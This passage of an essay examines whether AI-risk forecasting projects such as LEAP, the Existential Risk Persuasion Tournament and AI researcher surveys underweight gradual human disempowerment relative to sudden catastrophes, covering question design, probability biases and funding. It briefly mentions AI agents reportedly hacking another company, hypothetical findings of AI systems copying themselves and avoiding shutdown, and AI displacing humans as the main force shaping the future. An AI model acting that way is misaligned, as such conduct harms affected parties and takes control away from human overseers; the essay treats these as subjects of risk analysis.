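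A Wave 4 question comes closer to the way Kulveit and colleagues think people might lose their place in the economy. It concerns the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023, and had fallen to 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expected 7.8% at the end of 2040. If companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will learn the skills that would make employers need them later. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters blamed the wider economy rather than AI, so a low share would not be clear evidence of AI's effect.

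For culture, Wave 3 includes the share of American adults who use AI for companionship at least daily. A July 2025 poll put the share at 6%, and the median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. This measures reliance on AI but not whether the users are worse off.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly for opinions about that kind of harm in Wave 8. It found that 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. The table leaves these figures out because they are shares of people who hold a view, not probabilities. Counting only conventional forecasts would miss one of LEAP's plainest questions about a slow social harm.

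LEAP's designers have also asked about quantities that no agency publishes. Nobody officially reports the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, so they estimated it from about 36,000 daily trips by Waymo, the only company then offering them, and about 13.6 million daily trips in all:

36,000 / 13,600,000 ≈ 0.27%

If good reports are still missing when the question is due, the institute will resolve it with advice from at least three experts outside the panel. So a missing statistic is less of an obstacle than platform rules suggest, at least if the organizer has a research staff and an agreed definition of what to count.

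A question resolved by a panel's judgment doesn't need a statistic, and LEAP has used such questions for several broad subjects. In one, panelists predict what percentage of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question asks for a share of panelists, not a probability. A forecaster could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel will choose something else. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slow scenario depends on contested matters, such as how soon robots could do household chores.

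Other panel judgments concern AI's limitations, the barriers to its adoption and its historical importance. The organizers asked panelists to list AI's limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. None of the 30 questions is about which forms of human influence panelists expect to be weakest in 2040, but the organizers could use the same procedure to write one.

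### Risk questions outside LEAP

LEAP's early waves contain few questions about disasters, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute tends to study risk separately. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a team member explained that the institute usually studies risk in "self-contained projects" so that it can recruit people who know the subject well, but would include some risk questions in later waves. Counting only LEAP's questions therefore understates how much the institute asks about catastrophe.

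The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. The questions covered both short- and long-run threats, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. Catastrophe was the tournament's stated subject, so its prominence there is not evidence that organizers chose it for being easy to check. The tournament also included climate change, so a harm did not need to be sudden to qualify, although climate change has the advantage of long temperature records.

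The XPT's question about AI-caused extinction could cover a slow decline. It resolves Yes if the human population falls below 5,000 with AI as a direct or proximate cause, and unlike the tournament's catastrophe questions, it has no five-year limit. However, AI must have been substantially involved within the year before the event. If AI weakened governments for decades and a war without AI then killed nearly everyone, the question would probably resolve No.

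Another separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, covers slow economic change. It collects forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected labor force participation to decline slightly, in line with an aging population, and the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Whether a researcher finds a tilt toward sudden catastrophes therefore depends partly on which surveys they include. Someone who looked only at the XPT would see a heavy focus on mass death that is absent from the economic survey.

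### Wave 9

LEAP covered risk in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

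Multiplying the experts' medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives a chance of roughly 16% that the event happens by 2031. Metaculus forecasters gave 75% to the smaller of their two AI malfunction questions, which covers the years before 2032. Different people made these forecasts at different times, and the Metaculus question requires only a hundredth of the damage. Because the two questions belong to the same class and cover nearly the same years, a count doesn't show how much they differ.

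Two more questions concern the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, one from AI and the other from any cause. The table lists both as datable events because of the five-year window, although "thresholds on a death count" would also be a reasonable label. The institute reports its headline results for these questions separately under slow and rapid AI progress, so neither has a single unconditional figure to compare with the 62%.

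The remaining event that can be dated is a government restricting an AI system's initial release. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A restriction might follow a disaster, but it would also be some evidence that people could still control AI companies.

The threshold question in Wave 9 is the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. Making no assumption about AI progress, the median superforecaster and the median expert both predicted that it would stay near two. The wave's only level question is the annual loss from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For both questions, forecasters compared different rates of AI progress, so nobody has to trace individual crimes to AI. Cybercrime losses can grow through many small thefts, without any single event large enough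 to be called a catastrophe.

Excluding the questions about a catastrophe from any cause and a release restriction, four questions remain about harms that AI might cause or worsen. Two are about sudden disasters, and two track figures that could worsen year by year. This even split is weak evidence either way, since one more question would change the balance. But it makes a simple preference for sudden events less apparent in LEAP than one would expect from the platforms' rules.

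## How missing questions distort probability estimates

A set of forecasting questions can leave out slow harms and still produce accurate probabilities for the events it covers. Distortion requires a further mistake. Forecasters might misjudge AI risk as a whole because no question reminded them of one type of harm, or readers might take an accurate probability for a sudden event as the probability of any bad outcome.

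### Branches left off the list

Psychologists have studied the forecasters' mistake since the 1970s, mostly with problems unrelated to AI. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to break a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. It had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw one with three branches removed and weren't told about the change.

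People who saw the whole tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and about 39% to three branches that were missing from one of the shorter trees. People who saw that shorter tree should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. For the other shorter tree, the figure should have been 61% but was 23%. Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

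*Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) argues that when a fault tree has no branch for some fault, people may file that fault under a neighboring branch rather than forget it. That would be a sensible response to an ambiguous diagram, and it would make people seem to forget more than they do.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of hypothesis *A* against its alternative *B* is

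P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / [s(*A*) + s(*B*)]

where s is the support. If someone unpacks *A* into the separate possibilities *A*₁ and *A*₂, their combined support is at least as great as that of the original description:

s(*A*) ≤ s(*A*₁) + s(*A*₂)

Unpacking a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they remembered more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. Those who judged natural causes as a single category gave it 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

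Physicians showed the effect too. Tversky and Koehler also described an experiment in which Stanford physicians assessed a patient with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Others saw a longer list that named several of the remaining possibilities, and the probabilities they gave to those diagnoses and "none of the above" totaled 69%.

These results apply most directly to people who judge AI risk as a whole. They build the total from the outcomes that come to mind, and a slow loss of influence may not come to mind after a long series of questions about cyberattacks. The results apply less well to forecasters who answer separate questions. The probabilities for the causes of a breakdown must add up to 100%, so leaving one out raises the others. But an AI cyberattack and a slow decline in voters' influence can both happen, so a forecaster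 who ignores the decline won't necessarily overestimate the probability of the attack.

Practice also seems to help with narrow questions. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) found that events with a fixed date happened about as often as 202 active Metaculus users expected. Events given a 25% chance, for example, happened 23.2% of the time. So the broad judgments that matter most are probably more prone to this mistake than the narrow ones that platforms can score.

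Adding questions about slow harms would not automatically correct the bias toward sudden catastrophes. In *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two. An organizer who wrote one question about sudden disasters and six about slow ones might therefore lead forecasters to give the slow ones too much weight.

### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts came close to testing these effects on people who know the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three questions about the worst outcomes, so the team could compare the wordings.

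| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so estimates for it should be no higher than estimates for the general wording. Yet the median for loss of control is twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for loss of control. Support theory would predict this, because the narrower wording supplies a mechanism, while the broader one leaves people to think of their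 own.

Participants also divided 100% among possible long-run impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the means in the table. Support theory would also predict this lower mean, because here the survey spelled out the good futures as well.

None of this shows how much probability researchers give to disempowerment alone, because all three wordings combine it with extinction. A respondent who answered 5% might have been thinking only of extinction or only of a world where people survive without influence. To separate the two, AI Impacts would have to ask one random group about extinction only.

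A later survey round has the same limitation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports results that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median for the general wording had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

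How people are asked to express a probability can affect their estimate more than which outcome they are asked about. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' training may make them somewhat less prone to such effects. But those respondents, who were AI researchers, put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047 and on full automation of all occupations only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. If a survey asked about every slow harm, its estimates would still depend heavily on the format and wording of its questions.

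### Adding up the total

Readers can make their own mistake even when the forecasters have made none. Let *E* be a sudden catastrophe by some date and *S* a slow bad outcome by the same date. The total risk is the probability that at least one of them happens:

P(*E* or *S*) = P(*E*) + P(*S* and not *E*)

The last term covers only futures without the sudden catastrophe, so nobody counts a future with both harms twice. It can also be written as

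P(*S* and not *E*) = [1 − P(*E*)] × P(*S* | not *E*)

where P(*S* | not *E*) is the probability of the slow outcome if the sudden catastrophe doesn't happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that P(*E*) is 5% and P(*S* | not *E*) is 20%. The total is 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%. Someone who reads the 5% as the probability that AI turns out badly misses nearly four fifths of the risk. More careful forecasting of the sudden event hardly helps. If better evidence lowers P(*E*) to 4%, the total falls only to 23.2%.

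If P(*S* | not *E*) were 1% instead of 20%, the total would be just under 6%, and reading 5% as the total would do little harm. The size of the readers' mistake therefore depends on P(*S* | not *E*), which a portfolio of sudden events does not estimate. People who disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is can reasonably disagree about whether the same event forecast is misleading.

The two parts can also move in opposite directions. For example, if governments handed much of their cyberdefense and policing to AI systems, that could halve the invented P(*E*) to 2.5% but raise P(*S* | not *E*) to 23%. The total would rise slightly, to about 25%, but a forecasting platform that tracked only the sudden event would show the risk falling by half.

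### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Real forecasts show how much the choice of outcome can matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organizers recruited 22 people. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organizers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours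 on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics read the main arguments for worrying about AI, and both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side in which they tried to summarize each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

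The discussion changed the forecasts little. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which did not count as existential catastrophe unless extinction or collapse followed. This participant's forecast could therefore fall without them becoming more hopeful about human control.

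Participants and organizers also proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030. One of the best was METR or a similar group finding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair from opposite sides. Near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to matter much to either side's forecast. This is unsurprising when the forecast is about extinction, and it is weak evidence about how informative such effects would be to someone who worries about gradual disempowerment.

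At a participant's suggestion, the organizers added a survey about a wider range of outcomes, six of them severe. Three of the six were different routes to extinction, and a fourth was a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. In the other two, large numbers of people survive but live badly, with life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10, compared with an actual figure of about 5.7 for 2020–2022.

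| Outcome and period | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of six severe outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of six severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The project's summary contrasts estimates of 0.12% and 20% with estimates of 30% and 40%. The second pair uses a broader outcome and a period more than 900 years longer, so the contrast makes it look as though a broader definition of harm nearly ends the disagreement by itself. The figures for 2100 show that broadening the outcome alone reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6. Extending the period reduces it further to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the broader outcome widens the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer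 period then narrows it to 10. The groups disagree about when bad outcomes will come as well as about which ones to expect. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the median skeptic gave the six outcomes 20% and the median concerned participant gave them 1%.

The skeptics' own estimates show the readers' mistake more clearly than the gap between the groups does. The skeptics' median estimate for 2100 is 63 times as high for the six severe outcomes as for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's is less than twice as high. The question the project set out to study therefore excluded most of what the skeptics feared this century.

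In the survey, the median skeptic gave the three kinds of extinction 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%, and the halving of the population 1%. The median skeptic gave 4% to a miserable future caused mainly by people misusing AI, for example to build a global surveillance state, and 2.5% to one that nobody intended, which could come from accidents, misaligned AI or "other decentralized effects on society". These two futures account for 6.5 of the roughly 7.6 percentage points. The concerned group gave them only 2% and 1%, compared with 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction.

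These groups are small and were chosen because they disagreed, and adding medians can mislead. The concerned group's medians for the six separate outcomes add up to 23.5%, but its median for at least one of them happening was 35%. The skeptics' 30% for the next thousand years was calculated by subtracting their 70% median for none of the outcomes from 100%, but their medians for the three periods within that span add up to nearly 40%. These problems don't undermine the main contrast, because the gap between 0.12% and 7.6% is too large for rounding or the choice of average to explain.

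Even the broad survey does not capture gradual disempowerment well. If people lost their say over the economy but were rich and satisfied with their lives, that outcome would count as the survey's best future, where well-being exceeds 8 out of 10. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge gradually in a way that fit none of the resolution criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

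One question did address the loss of human control directly. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, although three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would be bad. The concerned group's median date was 55 years before 2100, but the group gave only a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, so at least some of its members apparently expected humans to lose their leading role without extinction or collapse.

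### Track records and events that come early

People often trust superforecasters' probability estimates about AI because of the forecasters' records on other questions. Those records include only questions that have already resolved, so slow outcomes take longer to appear in them.

Judging forecasts before their deadlines can make good ones look bad, even for sudden events. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008 for the following 30 years. In 2019, a series of earthquakes with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck an area of California where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. That forecast looks too low, but nobody can fairly judge the whole set until 2038, because a forecast can be resolved early only if the earthquake happens.

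Suppose there are 100 independent questions about AI disasters with a deadline 20 years away. Each disaster has a 40% chance of happening, spread evenly over the period, and forecasters correctly estimate that chance. After five years, about ten disasters have happened and their questions have resolved Yes, while the rest are still open. Someone who checks only the resolved questions finds that events forecast at 40% happened every time, and wrongly concludes that forecasters badly underestimate AI disasters. Lehmann shows the same effect in a simulation of 100,000 events with a forecaster who knows every true probability.

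The effect was small but measurable in real data. Lehmann collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had a scheduled resolution date still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. An analyst can remove the bias by excluding questions whose scheduled date has not yet passed, and Metaculus already adjusts for it in its public track record. The bias would matter more in a collection of AI questions with deadlines in 2050 or 2100, where early disasters might make up most of the resolved cases for decades.

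The possibility of an early answer may also change the forecasts themselves. On Metaculus, forecasters earn reputation points when a question resolves. If a disaster happens early, those who predicted it are rewarded early, whereas those who doubted it have to wait until the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann show that a forecaster who prefers early rewards then does best by exaggerating. In their simplest case, an event can happen in either of two periods and forecasters receive a Brier score. The best report is

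*G* = (*p* + *qr*) / (1 + *qr*)

where *p* is the forecaster's real probability for the event, *q* is the part of it that falls in the first period, and *r* is the extra weight the forecaster puts on an early reward. If *p* is 30%, *q* is 20% and *r* is 25%, the best report is about 33%.

Forecasts on Metaculus fit this prediction. For events with a true frequency of 30%, Hoga and Lehmann estimate that forecasters report 32.9% on average when the date is fixed and 36.4% when the event can happen at any time before the deadline. For events of the second kind with a true frequency of 70%, the average report is 79%. The difference between the two kinds of event remained when they compared forecasts by the same person and adjusted for topic. A tendency to overestimate how soon things will change could also produce a similar pattern. Hoga and Lehmann think this less likely because forecasts were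 too low on a limited set of questions about whether something would *not* happen.

Metaculus' question about an AI malfunction before 2032 is of the exposed kind because it can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that on such questions, events forecast at 75% happen about 66% of the time. Applying that average to AI is risky, because only about 3% of the predictions on such questions were about AI. Still, it gives the third claim some support that doesn't depend on forgotten branches, since the way platforms reward forecasters may lead them to overrate sudden events a little.

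Impatience makes forecasts too high from the start. Lehmann's selection effect does not cancel this exaggeration, because it makes sound forecasts look too low only after the fact. An analyst who kept the early cases could miss the exaggeration altogether, so Hoga and Lehmann excluded every question with a deadline after their data collection.

Even after such corrections, the record consists mostly of questions that resolved quickly. The median forecast in Hoga and Lehmann's data was made 118 days ahead, and most of Metaculus' long-term forecasts are missing because their questions have not resolved. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years. In one large competition for superforecasters and others, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecaster can therefore earn an excellent reputation without ever being tested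 on a process that takes decades, and that reputation can then make their probability estimate for 2100 seem more credible.

Experts may have some skill at forecasting slow processes. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others on slow-moving variables in world politics, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation from past rates, at least on some types of question. They were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Forecasts of a sudden catastrophe in 2090 have no better track record, so the lack of long-run evidence is a reason for caution about forecasts of both slow and sudden harms.

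### When the label changes

A well-made forecast can be accurate about the event in its resolution criteria even if it leaves out other harms, including slow ones. The skeptics' 0.12% estimate was for extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. It becomes misleading when someone presents it as the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. Abandoning precise questions would not correct that mislabeling.

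The reply holds for most of the evidence here. Metaculus users judged fixed-date events well, and the skeptics gave a much higher number when asked about more outcomes, so they had not forgotten the others. But the reply depends on estimates usually keeping their labels, and even specialists easily lose them. Grace and colleagues report their three question wordings under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, although every wording also covers disempowerment. Respondents may therefore have included slow harms in estimates that the heading presents as the probability of extinction.

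Journalists differ in how clearly they distinguish extinction from other catastrophes. Portfolio warns its readers that the AI Impacts figures are not probabilities of extinction alone. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article, addresses the question of whether AI will kill us all using the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about the death of at least 10% of humanity. The article gives the 10% definition, so an attentive reader can notice the difference, but someone who remembers only the headline and the number would confuse a disaster of that size with extinction.

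The label "skeptic" can also mislead. Participants were called skeptics because they gave low forecasts of extinction, but several objected that they were worried about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median skeptic gave a 7.6% chance of one of the six severe outcomes by 2100, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the label alone. Rosenberg and colleagues could report that figure because a participant had asked for one more survey.

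## Whether the estimates change priorities

Forecasts would skew priorities if funders, career advisers or governments relied on them to decide which AI risks deserve money and staff. Few public documents show anyone doing this. Much of the evidence comes from professional forecasters, and hardly any of it concerns a choice between sudden and slow harms.

### Who uses the forecasts

The clearest public case involves Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes it in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. Forecasters in the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament, predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests of their abilities, and progress on those tests had little bearing on why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient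 Giving later invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament in its write-up. Rosenberg heard that the forecasts had played a part in the decision. So the forecasts probably helped direct money to better measurement of AI, which could help people who worry about either kind of harm.

Rosenberg's other examples are harder to check because confidentiality prevents him from giving details. He says the institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He tells one reader that the work on company policies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks. Those are discrete catastrophes, so if the private influence is real, forecasts are most likely to have favored sudden harms in these policies. But the companies were already trying to track those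 dangers, and the forecasters may simply have answered the questions their clients brought.

Rosenberg also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report and the AI Index, two widely read surveys of the field. A citation shows that the writer found a number useful, but the writer might have ranked the risks the same way without it. He adds that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems, bases some of its advice on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. An early date makes most AI risks look more urgent, including those that develop slowly.

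One reader replied to Rosenberg that superforecasters' extinction estimates in the XPT were absurdly low, and that the institute's advice had plausibly made companies' policies worse. If so, the forecasts drew attention away from sudden catastrophe, the opposite of what critics who allege streetlight bias would expect.

Some of the most prominent probabilities of autumn 2026 were personal judgments rather than forecasts from a forecasting platform. In September, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its headline from his estimate and described lawmakers from Washington to Sacramento racing to impose new guardrails. The lawmakers may also have been reacting to an incident that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI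 hacked another company. Experts can also rank slow harms highly without a forecasting question. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a panel named the centralization of power as a top concern nearly as often as weapons and cyberattacks.

### The dispute over funding

Rosenberg was answering *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a trader who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year. It appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good. The trader estimates that the movement's funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and sees little sign that it has led to demonstrably better decisions about anything important. By contrast, donors to a malaria charity can point to about 200,000 lives saved. If forecasts were valuable, the trader argues, funders would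 pay teams of forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. The trader thinks forecasting gets funded because it is an enjoyable game that became part of the movement's culture.

Rosenberg accepts some of this criticism. He calls the impact of forecasting research "far from the dream" he has long had for it, and says typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. But he thinks it is fair to compare the institute with think tanks and organizations such as Our World in Data, which publish research that many people use a little. Because so much of the institute's influence is confidential, it has mainly shown the details to its funders and let them judge. The trader replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it.

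Others in the discussion took positions between these two. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform said that organizations and governments with combined spending of more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but expected the vast majority of interested organizations to do nothing substantive with them. An earlier commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* thought the funded platforms had achieved underwhelming publicly observable impact for the money, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

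If funders and governments hardly use forecasts, a set of questions skewed toward sudden catastrophes can do little harm through their decisions. People who think forecasting is valuable therefore have more reason than its critics to worry about what the questions leave out.

### What a probability leaves out

Even a funder who trusted every published probability would need other information to set priorities. A simple estimate of what a grant achieves is

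benefit = *p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the size of the loss if it happens, and *r* is the fraction of the probability that the grant removes. How tractable a problem is affects *r*, and so does neglect, because the first grant in an empty field usually achieves more than the hundredth in a crowded one.

Suppose that a sudden catastrophe and a slow one would be equally bad. The sudden one has a probability of 2%, and $10 million would cut that by 1% of its size, or 0.02 percentage points. The slow one is harder to influence, so the same money would cut its probability by only 0.25% of its size. The two grants achieve the same when

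*p* × 0.25% = 2% × 1%

which gives *p* = 8%. All the inputs are invented, but they show how far a ranking by probability can differ from a ranking by benefit.

| Probability of the slow harm | Cut from spending $10 million on it | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured, read as 0% | 0 | Sudden harm |
| 5% | 0.0125 points | Sudden harm |
| 8% | 0.02 points | Equal |
| 12% | 0.03 points | Slow harm |

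At 5%, the slow harm is two and a half times as likely as the sudden one but is still the lower priority. The 8% threshold depends on the other inputs. If forecasters had exaggerated the sudden risk and it was actually 1.5%, the threshold would fall to 6%. If the slow harm were as easy to reduce as the sudden one, the threshold would fall to 2%. If the slow harm were only half as bad, perhaps because everyone survives it, the threshold would rise to 16%. In this example, a mistake about tractability could matter much more than the modest exaggeration measured in Metaculus forecasts.

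A funder with no estimate for the slow harm may treat its probability as zero. If the true probability is 5%, the first $10 million should still go to the sudden harm. If it is 12%, spending that money on the sudden harm cuts risk by 0.02 percentage points instead of the possible 0.03.

The mistake can also matter more as the budget grows. Suppose a second $10 million would remove only half as much of the sudden risk as the first, or about 0.01 points. Spending it on a slow risk of 5% would remove more, 0.0125 points, so a funder with $20 million should split the money between the two risks. A funder who reads the slow risk as zero would never do so, however little the next grant against sudden catastrophe achieves. To avoid this, the funder needs only a rough idea of whether the slow risk is large enough to justify splitting the money.

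### Taleb, Tetlock and extreme losses

The calculation gives each harm a single size, but a disaster might kill dozens of people or billions. In 2022 the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his colleagues attacked forecasting tournaments for this reason, calling the superforecasting program a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

Someone who wants to protect against extreme losses needs to know the probability of a loss above each possible size, which statisticians call a survival function. A yes-or-no question gives only one point on it. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters correctly give a 10% chance of an AI accident that kills more than 1,000 people, and that for higher tolls the probability falls as

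P(deaths > *x*) = 10% × (1,000 / *x*)^*a*

The chance of more than a million deaths is 1 in 10 million if *a* is 2 and 1 in 10,000 if *a* is 1. If we count only accidents above the threshold and cap the toll at eight billion, the expected number of deaths is about 200 in the first case and 1,700 in the second. Well over half of the 1,700 come from accidents that kill more than a million people. The right answer to the yes-or-no question is still 10% in both cases. Questions with different thresholds, like the two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions, add points to the curve, but the largest losses would occur so rarely that a platform could hardly test forecasts of them.

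Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to estimate survival functions. US intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to short-term questions, and question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'.

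They also argue that improving accuracy and guarding against extreme losses are separate tasks. An analyst tries to tell real threats from false ones, while a policymaker decides how many false alarms are acceptable. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch 50% of real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of threats would raise those rates to 90% and 96%. Better forecasting therefore helps least when a policymaker wants to miss almost nothing, which is close to what Taleb recommends for threats to whole systems.

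Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably become less useful as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. But they don't think Taleb can do without probabilities. If policymakers had to act on every frightening story, anyone who could imagine a disaster could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. To dismiss some stories and not others, policymakers have to judge how likely each one is, even if they never write down a number.

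Tetlock's reply is also a problem for people who worry about gradual disempowerment. If they ask for money to address it without giving a probability, the funder still has to assume one.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the slow risk

The 80,000 Hours profile of gradual disempowerment shows how an adviser can rank a risk without a forecast. The organization labels the profile "exploratory" and gives no probability. It is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, partly because it finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It still considers the problem potentially very important and recommends research by people who know subjects such as history, economics and political science.

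The profile lists four reasons for giving the problem less priority. Advanced AI might help people solve it, if they avoid the other risks. AI systems that are not scheming against people might be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There might be no good solutions. And a future in which AI systems hold power might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. The first two reasons mainly concern probability, the third tractability, and the last the size of the loss. A resolvable question about wages or elections would help assess only some of them.

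Nothing in the profile suggests that a low forecast lowered the problem's priority. The lack of any forecast may have added to the uncertainty, but 80,000 Hours is also unsure what anyone could do about the problem, and a good probability estimate would not change that.

Kulveit's account of how people set part of the subject aside doesn't involve forecasting either. In an online discussion of the paper, he considers the problem that people's values conflict, so an AI system that tries to extrapolate them could reach almost any result, including a very bad one. He distrusts two common responses, assuming the problem away and leaving it to future AI systems. Both let people agree that the problem is real without working on it. But he acknowledges that current AI systems sometimes extrapolate people's values surprisingly sensibly.

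### Whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk

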